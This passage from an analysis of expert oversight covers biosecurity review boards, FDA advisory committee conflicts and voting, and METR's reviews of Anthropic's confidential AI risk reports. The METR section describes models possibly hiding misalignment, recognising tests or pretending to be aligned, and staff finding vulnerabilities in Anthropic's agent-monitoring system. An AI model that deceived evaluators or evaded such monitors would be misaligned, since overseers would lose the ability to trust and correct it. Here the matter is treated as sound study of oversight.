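The delay holds up researchers' work. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects can move forward only when both the guidance and the review body are in place. NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, 虎嗅网 reports, and about half of them involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Other suspended projects studied antibodies and didn't use a pathogen directly. A competent panel might clear many of these quickly. Until the panel has members, every flagged project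 stays on hold regardless of its risk, and nobody has to sign a reason for holding it.

### The board in the Risky Research Review Act

Some members of Congress want to establish a review board by law. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent agency within the executive branch. Under the 2024 text, the President would appoint nine members "without regard to political affiliation". The GAO says the board would review and approve federal funding for high-risk research. This is a stronger power than the White House gave its own review body.

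| | P3CO review group | Review body in the 2026 policy | Board in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | HHS | Not specified, though funding agencies set up the body | The President |
| Number of members | Not published | Not specified | Nine |
| Place in government | Inside HHS | Run through a contractor | Independent agency |
| Power over funding | Advice | Advice | Approval |

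The bill makes responsibility clearer than the policy does. Everyone would know who had chosen the nine members, and an agency couldn't quietly ignore them. A fixed number also makes empty seats obvious, whereas the policy's review body could shrink, as NSABB has, without breaking any rule about its size.

The promise about political affiliation is hard to verify because it concerns the President's motives. Outsiders could count how many of the nine members belonged to his party but couldn't prove that he had taken party into account. Congress set a rule that anyone can check for the Federal Election Commission, where no more than three of the six members may belong to the same party. Party balance makes little sense as a way to choose virologists, but requiring several bodies to nominate candidates, for instance, would stop one person from controlling all nine seats.

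Nine people could cover the 13 fields on the White House's list only if some of them counted for more than one. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text, the board could add new categories of research to its own remit by majority vote, as long as it published them in the Federal Register. Five presidential appointees could therefore extend federal control to more kinds of biological research.

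The board would thus be more independent of the funding agencies but more dependent on the White House. People who think that NIH protected its own research for too long may welcome that change, while those who remember how quickly Kennedy replaced the vaccine committee may not. A committee sent the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) to the full chamber without amendment in September 2025. If both chambers don't pass it before the present Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

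## Drug and vaccine advisory committees: what conflicts of interest do to votes

The pathogen panels have voted too rarely, and published too little about how each member voted, for anyone to measure whether members' financial interests affect their judgment. By contrast, members of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new medicines have cast thousands of votes. An official reads out the members' declared interests at the start of each meeting, and the FDA publishes a transcript that records each member's vote, so researchers can compare how members with and without conflicts voted on the same drug after hearing the same evidence.

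Committee members with conflicts of interest vote slightly differently, on average, from members without them, though the difference is large for one kind of conflict. The government gave conflicts of interest as its main public reason for dismissing the whole federal vaccine committee in June 2025. By then, few of the committee's members were declaring any.

### How members with conflicts vote

In 2005 an FDA committee considered the risks of three painkillers, Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex. It voted 17 to 13 to keep Bextra on the market and 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return. Ten of the voters had ties to the makers. According to Columbia Journalism Review, which summarised a New York Times investigation, those ten voted 9 to 1 in favour of each of these two drugs. Without their votes, the committee would have voted 12 to 8 to withdraw Bextra and 14 to 8 against letting Vioxx return.

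That meeting was unusual. Lurie and colleagues studied the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004 (*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, 2006). They worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure, so they had no obvious reason to play conflicts down. At least one voter declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but members were recused only 1% of the times they attended. The researchers also examined one yes-or-no vote on a drug from each of 76 meetings and found that leaving out the members with conflicts would not have reversed any of the results.

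Excluding members with conflicts of interest would have changed some margins. In contested votes, members with any conflict were 10% more likely to favour the drug than members without one (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). If 60% of members without conflicts voted for a drug, about 66% of members with conflicts would. On a typical panel of 13 with four conflicted members, the drug would gain about a quarter of a vote.

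Lurie and colleagues also report that removing conflicted members would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they measured the margin in votes and included unanimous meetings. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three members have conflicts, removing them cuts the margin from 12 to 9 even though everyone agreed.

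The clearest effect came from ties to the sponsor's competitors. Members with such ties were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, though one might expect them to be harder on a rival's product. Ties to the sponsor itself showed no clear effect, but that estimate came from only 11 meetings and was compatible with a large effect in either direction. The FDA may have screened out people with the worst sponsor ties before the meetings. Alternatively, people who take industry money from any company may already tend to think well of new drugs. In that case, the declared conflict is partly a sign of existing bias, and selling the shares or ending the contract would not change the vote.

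*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), a much larger study, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only tie was to the sponsor had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members who had no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor had nearly five times the odds of members without ties, which would raise a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor to 83%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no such bias.

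This makes sense if dependence on a company matters more than the money itself. A cardiologist who advises six companies can risk annoying one of them. But a doctor may also join a company's advisory board because she already admires its drug, and researchers can't separate that from the effect of the fee using voting records.

The answer also depends on what counts as a conflict. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition had a weak tendency to vote for approval. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to do so. They found stronger evidence that votes depended on members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise.

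"Has industry ties" is therefore too vague a description of a reviewer. Readers need to know the company, the kind of tie and whether the reviewer has other clients. FDA disclosures gave more detail about each tie after new guidance in 2002. Officials almost always stated its type, its value in dollar ranges and whether it was with the sponsor or a competitor. But the guidance did not require them to name the competitor, and the share of disclosures that did so fell from 54% to 1%.

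Committee meetings also include people other than the voting members. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances of sponsors flying in someone to speak during the public comment session. Most committees now also have patient and consumer representatives. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (October 2026), Kanter and Mankowitz pointed out that the FDA had paid less attention to these representatives' links with industry-funded groups than to the scientists' conflicts.

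Experts without conflicts are harder to find in some fields than in others. Voters on the anaesthetics committee declared a conflict at 51% of their attendances, compared with 10% on the reproductive health committee. The rate was 20% or lower on seven of the 16 committees. An appointing authority's claim that it has to appoint experts with conflicts may therefore be true for anaesthetics but not for some other fields.

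### Money that arrives after the vote

All these studies count ties that members had declared by the day of the meeting. Charles Piller's investigation for Science (2018) covered the money that 107 physicians received after voting on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. From 2013 to 2016, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. Of those 40, 26 received more than $100,000 and seven received more than $1 million.

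One of them, the cardiologist Jonathan Halperin, sat on the panel that voted 7 to 1 for AstraZeneca's clot-preventing drug Brilinta in 2010. AstraZeneca and its competitors later paid or reimbursed him more than $200,000 for consulting, honoraria and accommodation. He said the prospect of money had not influenced his vote, though he agreed that expected rewards could lead people to act badly.

The figures don't show that companies were rewarding votes, because Piller didn't compare members who voted yes with members who voted no, or with equally eminent doctors who had never served. Leading specialists attract consulting offers whether or not they sit on a panel, and a competitor has little reason to reward someone for voting to approve a rival's drug.

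But even without a promise of future work, a member who knows that companies hire friendly experts may hesitate to antagonise a company. The FDA's forms cover prospective employers but not payments a member only hopes for, so they cannot catch this. Some medical organisations ask people who write treatment guidelines to avoid ties with affected companies for a period afterwards. The same rule would suit any panel whose members might later work for the company they reviewed, though the panel would lose some candidates.

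Science found a more straightforward failure when it checked earlier ties. Eleven of the 17 highest earners had acknowledged support from competitors in journal articles from around the time they served, and five of the 11 had also acknowledged support from a maker. The FDA had not publicly noted any of these ties or issued any waivers. Halperin said he had told the agency about his ties, but the agency told the magazine it could not find his forms.

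The same thing happened later with an Abbott heart device. KFF Health News' *Ten Doctors on FDA Panel Reviewing Abbott Heart Device Had Financial Ties* reports that most of the FDA's advisers had received payments from Abbott or done research it funded. The agency did not disclose this, although anyone could look it up in a federal database. One member was linked to hundreds of payments totaling almost $200,000. "No conflicts declared" can therefore mean that members had none, that they failed to report them, or that officials knew about them and decided they didn't count.

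### Following the earlier votes

Until 2007, FDA committee members voted aloud, one at a time in seating order. When a chairman called for the first vote on Vioxx in 1999, the member he turned to replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since then, members have voted electronically at the same moment, and each announces their vote for the record after the system has locked the votes. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) lists the suspicion of collusion with drug companies among the reasons for keeping the votes public.

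The switch let researchers test whether members had been copying one another's votes. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and 29% when they voted at the same time. That gap alone is weak evidence of copying, because the later questions might have been harder.

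To isolate copying, they built a model in which each member forms a private opinion that is right about 80% of the time. Some members vote on that opinion alone, while others also consider the votes they have just heard. The sequence of yes and no votes shows how common the second type is, because only those members respond to earlier votes. The simultaneous votes show how members behave when they cannot copy each other.

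Newham and Midjord estimate that about half the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only about 9% of votes changed as a result, because the earlier votes usually agreed with the member's own assessment. Temporary members were more willing to follow earlier votes than regular members were (55% against 38%). This is a concern for one-off panels, because all their members are new.

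Even 9% is enough for voting in turn to make unanimity much more common. In Newham and Midjord's simulation of an evenly balanced question, a committee was unanimous 25% of the time when its members voted in turn, and 9% of the time when members with private opinions of the same quality voted simultaneously.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a later study in *Management Science* of 563 drug and device meetings from 1999 to 2016, puts more weight on the discussion before the vote. After the switch to simultaneous voting, discussions covered more subjects, quieter members spoke relatively more, and members directed a larger share of their questions to one another. The wider discussion accounted for just over half the fall in unanimity, and the remaining effect, which would reflect less copying of earlier votes, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The proposed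 explanation is that members who can no longer hear colleagues' votes before casting their own have to ask beforehand what those colleagues think.

The two explanations are compatible, and both favour voting at the same time. The second study also followed drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved:

| | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a unanimous vote, according to Newham and Midjord | 48% | 29% |
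| Questions with a unanimous vote, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* | 45% | 26% |
| Drugs later withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drugs later given a boxed warning, the most serious kind | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |

Committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs after the change, so they had not simply become stricter. Still, eleven withdrawals are too few to prove anything, and the older drugs had been on sale longer, so their problems had more time to appear. The gap in boxed warnings is too large to be luck, but every committee changed its voting at about the same time, so some other change at the FDA might explain the gap.

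In the same study, meetings whose members had larger financial conflicts covered more diverse information, perhaps because the FDA lets such people serve only when they know something that others don't. If so, excluding them would deprive committees of some information, and this loss would not show up in a count of votes.

Simultaneous voting doesn't stop the first speaker from influencing the rest, either. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on a heart device panel between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats had them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted at once. If members were simply copying each other, late voters would have joined the majority. The early speakers probably set the terms of the discussion instead, and collecting a written judgment from each member before anyone speaks would address that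 better than simultaneous voting.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Panels usually respond to worries about conflicts by disclosing them, on the theory that readers will then discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested that theory with jars of coins. Some participants estimated a jar's value after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for accuracy. Each got advice from someone who had examined the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

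Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those who knew the estimators would learn of their conflict about $24. The estimators discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough. Their own estimates rose from about $17 without disclosure to about $19 with it, so disclosure left them worse off.

Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons for the inflated advice. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or they may feel that it is acceptable to mislead a client who has been warned. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), they found support for both reasons, and also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. This is another argument for publishing dissents, because a reader who has only the majority's report and a list of its members'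 shareholdings has nothing to compare the report with.

This may not fully apply to real experts, because the advisers in the first experiment had no reputation to protect, and a panel member can't inflate a yes-or-no vote by $4. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin jar experiment in which advisers did have reputations at stake. They concluded that compulsory disclosure could still make matters worse, and that it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients, though government panels rarely have competitors.

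Other experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the point is good. In real life, an adviser with a conflict usually believes what she says, and a reader doesn't know how much to discount her advice.

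Disclosing conflicts is still better than keeping them secret. Officials can't recuse a member for a tie they never learn about, and researchers couldn't have measured the effect of sponsor ties on votes if the FDA had kept them all secret. Having to announce a tie may also persuade some experts to give it up. But when a panel lets a conflicted member vote and then publishes the conflict, it leaves readers with the hardest task, which is judging how much the conflict influenced the vote.

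### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

Health Secretary Kennedy dismissed the vaccine committee's 17 members on 9 June 2025. In the Wall Street Journal that day, he argued that persistent conflicts of interest had damaged public confidence and that the committee had become a rubber stamp for vaccines. In its announcement, his department gave the additional reason that the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of the members until 2028.

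Two months later, Genevieve Kanter (the Pham-Kanter of the 2014 study), Toni Mankowitz and Peter Lurie published figures in JAMA on how common such conflicts were. In 2000, 43% of the committee's members had reported one. By 2024, 5% had, or about one member in a committee of 17. The reported decline is hard to dismiss as favoritism toward the FDA, because Lurie has spent much of his career criticizing the agency for tolerating conflicts.

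Kennedy's description would have been fair in 2000. The 5% figure may be too low, as his defenders could argue, because it counts only the conflicts members reported, and the FDA panels show that official disclosures can miss a lot. But checking the members against the federal payments database would have identified the people to remove. Dismissing everyone also removed the members who had no conflict.

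The rubber stamp complaint is about bias or a shared outlook. It may have some merit, since people who devote their careers to vaccination presumably tend to favour vaccines. But a high approval rate is weak evidence of either, because manufacturers normally bring the committee only products that have already passed clinical trials and an FDA review. The department's third reason, the wish for a majority, is unrelated to conflicts of interest.

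The first eight replacements Kennedy appointed included Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff, who had both worked as paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. Payment for work against a company is as much a financial interest as payment from the company itself. The fees don't prove that either man voted for money, just as an industry grant wouldn't have proved that their predecessors did.

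The new committee voted to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns and on COVID-19 shots. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. According to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026), they challenged the committee's new membership and the changes to the vaccine schedule under the law on how agencies make decisions. In March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy suspended 13 appointments and the committee's votes. He also blocked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's January cut to the number of routine childhood vaccines.

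According to Raymond, Murphy wrote that Kennedy had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. At the appeal hearing on 6 October, the government's lawyer argued that the order had left the committee without a quorum, and that Kennedy could not safely fill the seats because the court might block the next appointees too. By then the committee had cancelled two meetings. The medical groups' lawyer replied that keeping the 13 off the committee protected public health.

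The government justified the dismissal by citing conflicts of interest, but the court case that followed was about competence and balance. These are harder to measure than shareholdings, but the old and new committees differed most on them. An appointing authority that promises to remove conflicts can also change a panel's expertise and opinions, so outsiders should compare the old and new members on all three.

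An agency can also consult its committees less without changing them. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* reports that, for prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021, the FDA followed its advisers in most cases but asked them to vote less and less often. When they disagreed, the FDA was more often the side that favoured approval.

### What changes when the evidence is secret

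The findings about voting procedure apply most easily to panels that read withheld hazard data. Members can write down their judgments before the discussion and vote simultaneously with almost no extra effort and without revealing anything dangerous. The case for doing so is probably stronger for secret panels, because Newham and Midjord found that voting in turn does most harm when members' information is poor, and members who have had two hours with a manuscript and a briefing they can't question are not well informed.

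Pham-Kanter's distinction between having one source of money and having several should carry over too, since it concerns how people respond to dependence, which is not specific to medicines. This is a problem for small fields. A drug specialist can work for a dozen companies, but a scientist who studies enhanced viruses may have only one government agency to ask for money.

The size of these effects can't be applied directly to panels that review withheld hazard data. FDA officials had removed some of the worst conflicts before anyone voted. The remaining members knew their votes would be public, and they heard from the agency's own reviewers as well as the company. A panel that hears only the reviewed party's account and votes in private lacks those protections, so the 10% figure may well be too low for it. Private voting could also reduce the effect, because a company can't easily reward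 a vote it never learns about.

Outsiders could not tell whether conflicts sway a hazard panel's votes, even if the panel published every vote. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 66%, a researcher would need about 1,000 votes from members with conflicts and as many from members without. The US biosecurity board, with 18 people voting, would have to vote more than 100 times to produce that many. The current lack of evidence that conflicts have swayed a panel of this kind therefore does not show that they haven't.

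Members' declarations are also harder to check outside medicine. Reporters caught the FDA's omissions because drug and device companies must report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes them. Federal research grants are public too, but a consulting fee from a company that makes neither drugs nor devices need not appear in any register, so outsiders may see only what the panel itself discloses.

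## METR's reviews of Anthropic's confidential risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, chose METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI systems, as the outside reviewer of its safety claims, and it decides what METR may see. A drug company, by contrast, has no say in who sits on the FDA committee that judges its product. METR published five rounds of review of Anthropic's confidential evidence between October 2025 and November 2026. The terms of the review and METR's opinion of the evidence both changed nearly every time.

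### What Anthropic claims

Researchers call an AI model misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic published its first report on this danger as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's later reports also cover automated research by AI systems, which could speed up AI development until people can't keep up with the risks.

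The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) consists of eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models probably have no strong abilities that its testers have missed, and that known misalignment will do little harm. It considers a model very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the damage a misaligned model could do.

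Anthropic's argument depends mostly on the claim about unnoticed misalignment. If that claim is wrong, Anthropic says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The evidence for the claim comes from Anthropic's experience with earlier models, training experiments designed to go wrong, a study of how it trained the current models and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence.

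Nearly all this evidence is internal, so outsiders need someone to review it for them. Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment, but a model can hardly be independent when reviewing the case for its own safety.

### METR's staff, money and rules

METR began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and the Alignment Research Center's founder, Paul Christiano, had both worked at OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. METR's website lists more than two dozen technical staff.

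METR relies on donations. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, so Anthropic can't punish an unfavorable review by withholding a fee. METR also bars donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the companies that build the most advanced models.

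METR does accept free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge customers for. It describes the amount as significant and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. METR could presumably afford to buy access to public models now, but donors can't buy it access to models that Anthropic hasn't released.

METR's conflict of interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments. METR decides for itself how far to reduce them, whereas the FDA has formal procedures for recusal and waivers, which produce decisions that others can later question. The coin jar experiments suggest that readers tend to make too little allowance for the conflicts METR discloses.

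The organisation also has strict rules about what its staff may say. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but it also keeps the evidence from colleagues who might have spotted a mistake. The levels also cover METR's funding and its relations with AI companies, so some of the facts an outsider would want to judge METR's independence may be confidential.

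### From October 2025 to May 2026

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other material. METR endorsed the overall risk estimate but doubted some of the arguments. It thought the redactions were justified on balance.

Reading both the full and redacted versions of a report is a simple and valuable form of access, because the reviewer can tell the public whether the cuts change a reader's understanding of the risks without revealing what was cut. But the reviewer can only check what the company wrote down, and METR admitted that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

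The next report covered a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. On 12 March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of it, one of the version dated 11 February and one of a revised draft received on 3 March. An appendix listed the differences between the two reviews, and METR promised an update if the final public report differed in a way that affected its opinions. These steps are good practice because a company could otherwise get a favourable review and then change the text.

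METR (2026) also read five passages that Anthropic kept out of the public version. It could compare what Anthropic told it with its own measurements of the model's time horizon (the length of tasks the model can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person), so Anthropic did not select all the evidence available to METR. METR again agreed that the risk was very low. Two weeks later, it reported a separate exercise in which one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

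In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, and this time it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR had good reason to distrust such answers, because in an experiment it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 19% slower. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

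Anthropic did not ask for comments on any specific redactions this time, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal test suites and the survey. METR had seen some of this evidence in other projects but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A company that summarises its evidence instead of printing it has nothing to redact, so the absence of redactions is reassuring only when readers know how much the original document contained.

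### Anthropic's veto over the October review

On 20 October 2026, METR gave its verdict on the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication.

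METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but it thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This challenges the most important claim in Anthropic's argument. Because the reassurance rests mainly on the models' limited capabilities, it will not last as Anthropic keeps making them more capable.

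The reviewers also found that the internal version contained examples the public one left out, and that these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have known this without the review, and they still can't see the examples.

Anthropic removed nothing from the review. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's comments, mostly to the wording, but did not change any conclusion during the publication process. The lack of removals is informative, because readers would have seen a different statement if Anthropic had made cuts. But readers learn almost nothing from the fact that Anthropic didn't veto this review, because they never see vetoed reviews and so can't tell from the published ones how often Anthropic uses its veto.

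Outsiders can instead look for risk reports with no matching review on METR's dated public list of its work. But a missing review could also mean that METR was busy or that Anthropic never asked for one.

Anthropic had even more control over a shorter text that September. METR (2026) evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, under an unpaid agreement, and drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on it. METR relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic, such as scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR disclosed all this in a note at the top of the page, and anyone who reads the note will treat the summary as a joint statement.

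### The November assessment

The assessment METR published on 5 November went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic paid METR nothing but supplied free tokens, which the staff used mostly for data analysis.

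*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. In March it had independent evidence because it could compare its own measurements with Anthropic's, but in November most of what it knew came from Anthropic's records and staff.

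METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Part of the evidence was a composite benchmark score, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR based the rest of its case on its judgment of evidence that readers mostly can't see.

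METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

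Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. If so, the redactions reduce a danger to the public, since faster AI development elsewhere would add to the risks that METR studied at Anthropic's request, without being hired by anyone. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular cut, and for this kind of evidence both may support the same cut. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, made both arguments on X and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

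The findings METR could publish were still useful. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was accurate but misleading, and only someone with the private version could have shown this.

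On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came 113 days after 15 July, a delay that makes the warning less useful because Anthropic may be advancing at twice its old speed.

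The five rounds compare as follows:

| Date | What METR saw | What Anthropic controlled | What the public couldn't see | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions, and other material | Cuts to its own report | Redacted passages | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| 12 March 2026 | Unredacted report, other evidence and METR's own measurements | Cuts to its own report | Five passages | Agreed that the risk was very low |
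| 8 May 2026 | February report, and some evidence from other projects | Which evidence to include | Internal tests, monitoring and survey details | Conclusion not adequately supported |
| 20 October 2026 | Internal version of the August report only | Veto and redaction of METR's review | Examples left out of the public report | Probably low risk, but far from adequate evidence |
| 5 November 2026 | Private report, internal data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Low risk in July, but warning threshold plausibly crossed |

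Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, which it could have vetoed, but cut a great deal from the November one, which was based on much better access. The October reviewers had only a report that Anthropic had already written for others to read, while the November team had seen raw figures and talked to the researchers. When a confidential reviewer learns more, there is more to redact. The November assessment was therefore better informed, but its readers could check less of the reasoning.

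The summary of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) simplifies the verdict further. It states that Anthropic is developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year" but omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3.

### Disagreement among METR's staff

METR doesn't take formal votes like an FDA committee. In November it attributed the main estimate to most of the people who had worked on the assessment. Readers can tell that at least one person disagreed, but not how many did or whether they thought the estimate was too high or too low. On a team of four, "most" could mean that a quarter disagreed. METR could have published each person's estimate anonymously without revealing anything confidential about Anthropic.

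Individual staff can also publish their own views. Thomas Kwa did this in an analysis of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, noting that the assumptions and conclusion were his own and that others at METR disagreed. He added that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had. This disclosure is candid, but it also shows METR staff relying on a product of a company they assess.

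Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, has argued for more openness than METR achieved in November. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which she wrote in a personal capacity in September, argues that outside scientists may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions and should be able to read the evidence and form their own view. She added that this would also let scientists evaluate the evaluators and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. She accepted that some redactions were unavoidable.

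By her account, METR came close to her standard in its August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. She thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could. A careful reader could not do that with the November assessment, which appeared six weeks after her essay.

### Anthropic's October terms

In mid-October, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs. Expertise includes understanding how tests can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to be aligned. Independence means that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money or for their operations. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

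Anthropic has given a METR team what it calls "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require some redactions.

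METR set out its side of such arrangements that month in *Our approach to working with AI companies*. The most useful part for outsiders is METR's right, which it used in November, to disclose that a company has made redactions and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material. Without that right, a reader could mistake a heavily redacted report for a complete one.

Whether METR meets Anthropic's own standard of independence depends on how strictly one reads it. METR takes no money from the company. But it uses free tokens from Anthropic, and its embedded team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers, so it depends on the company's operations for this job. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable if the evidence can't leave Anthropic's offices, just as bank supervisors work inside banks, and it matters less than who can end the arrangement.

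EconoTimes also reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An embedded team may learn a lot from conversations and internal documents, but a second team can't easily repeat that work to check the result.

### Is METR a meaningful check?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this kind of access in September and compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside bank employees. Gyges (2026) replied harshly to the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answering "No" to the title's question.

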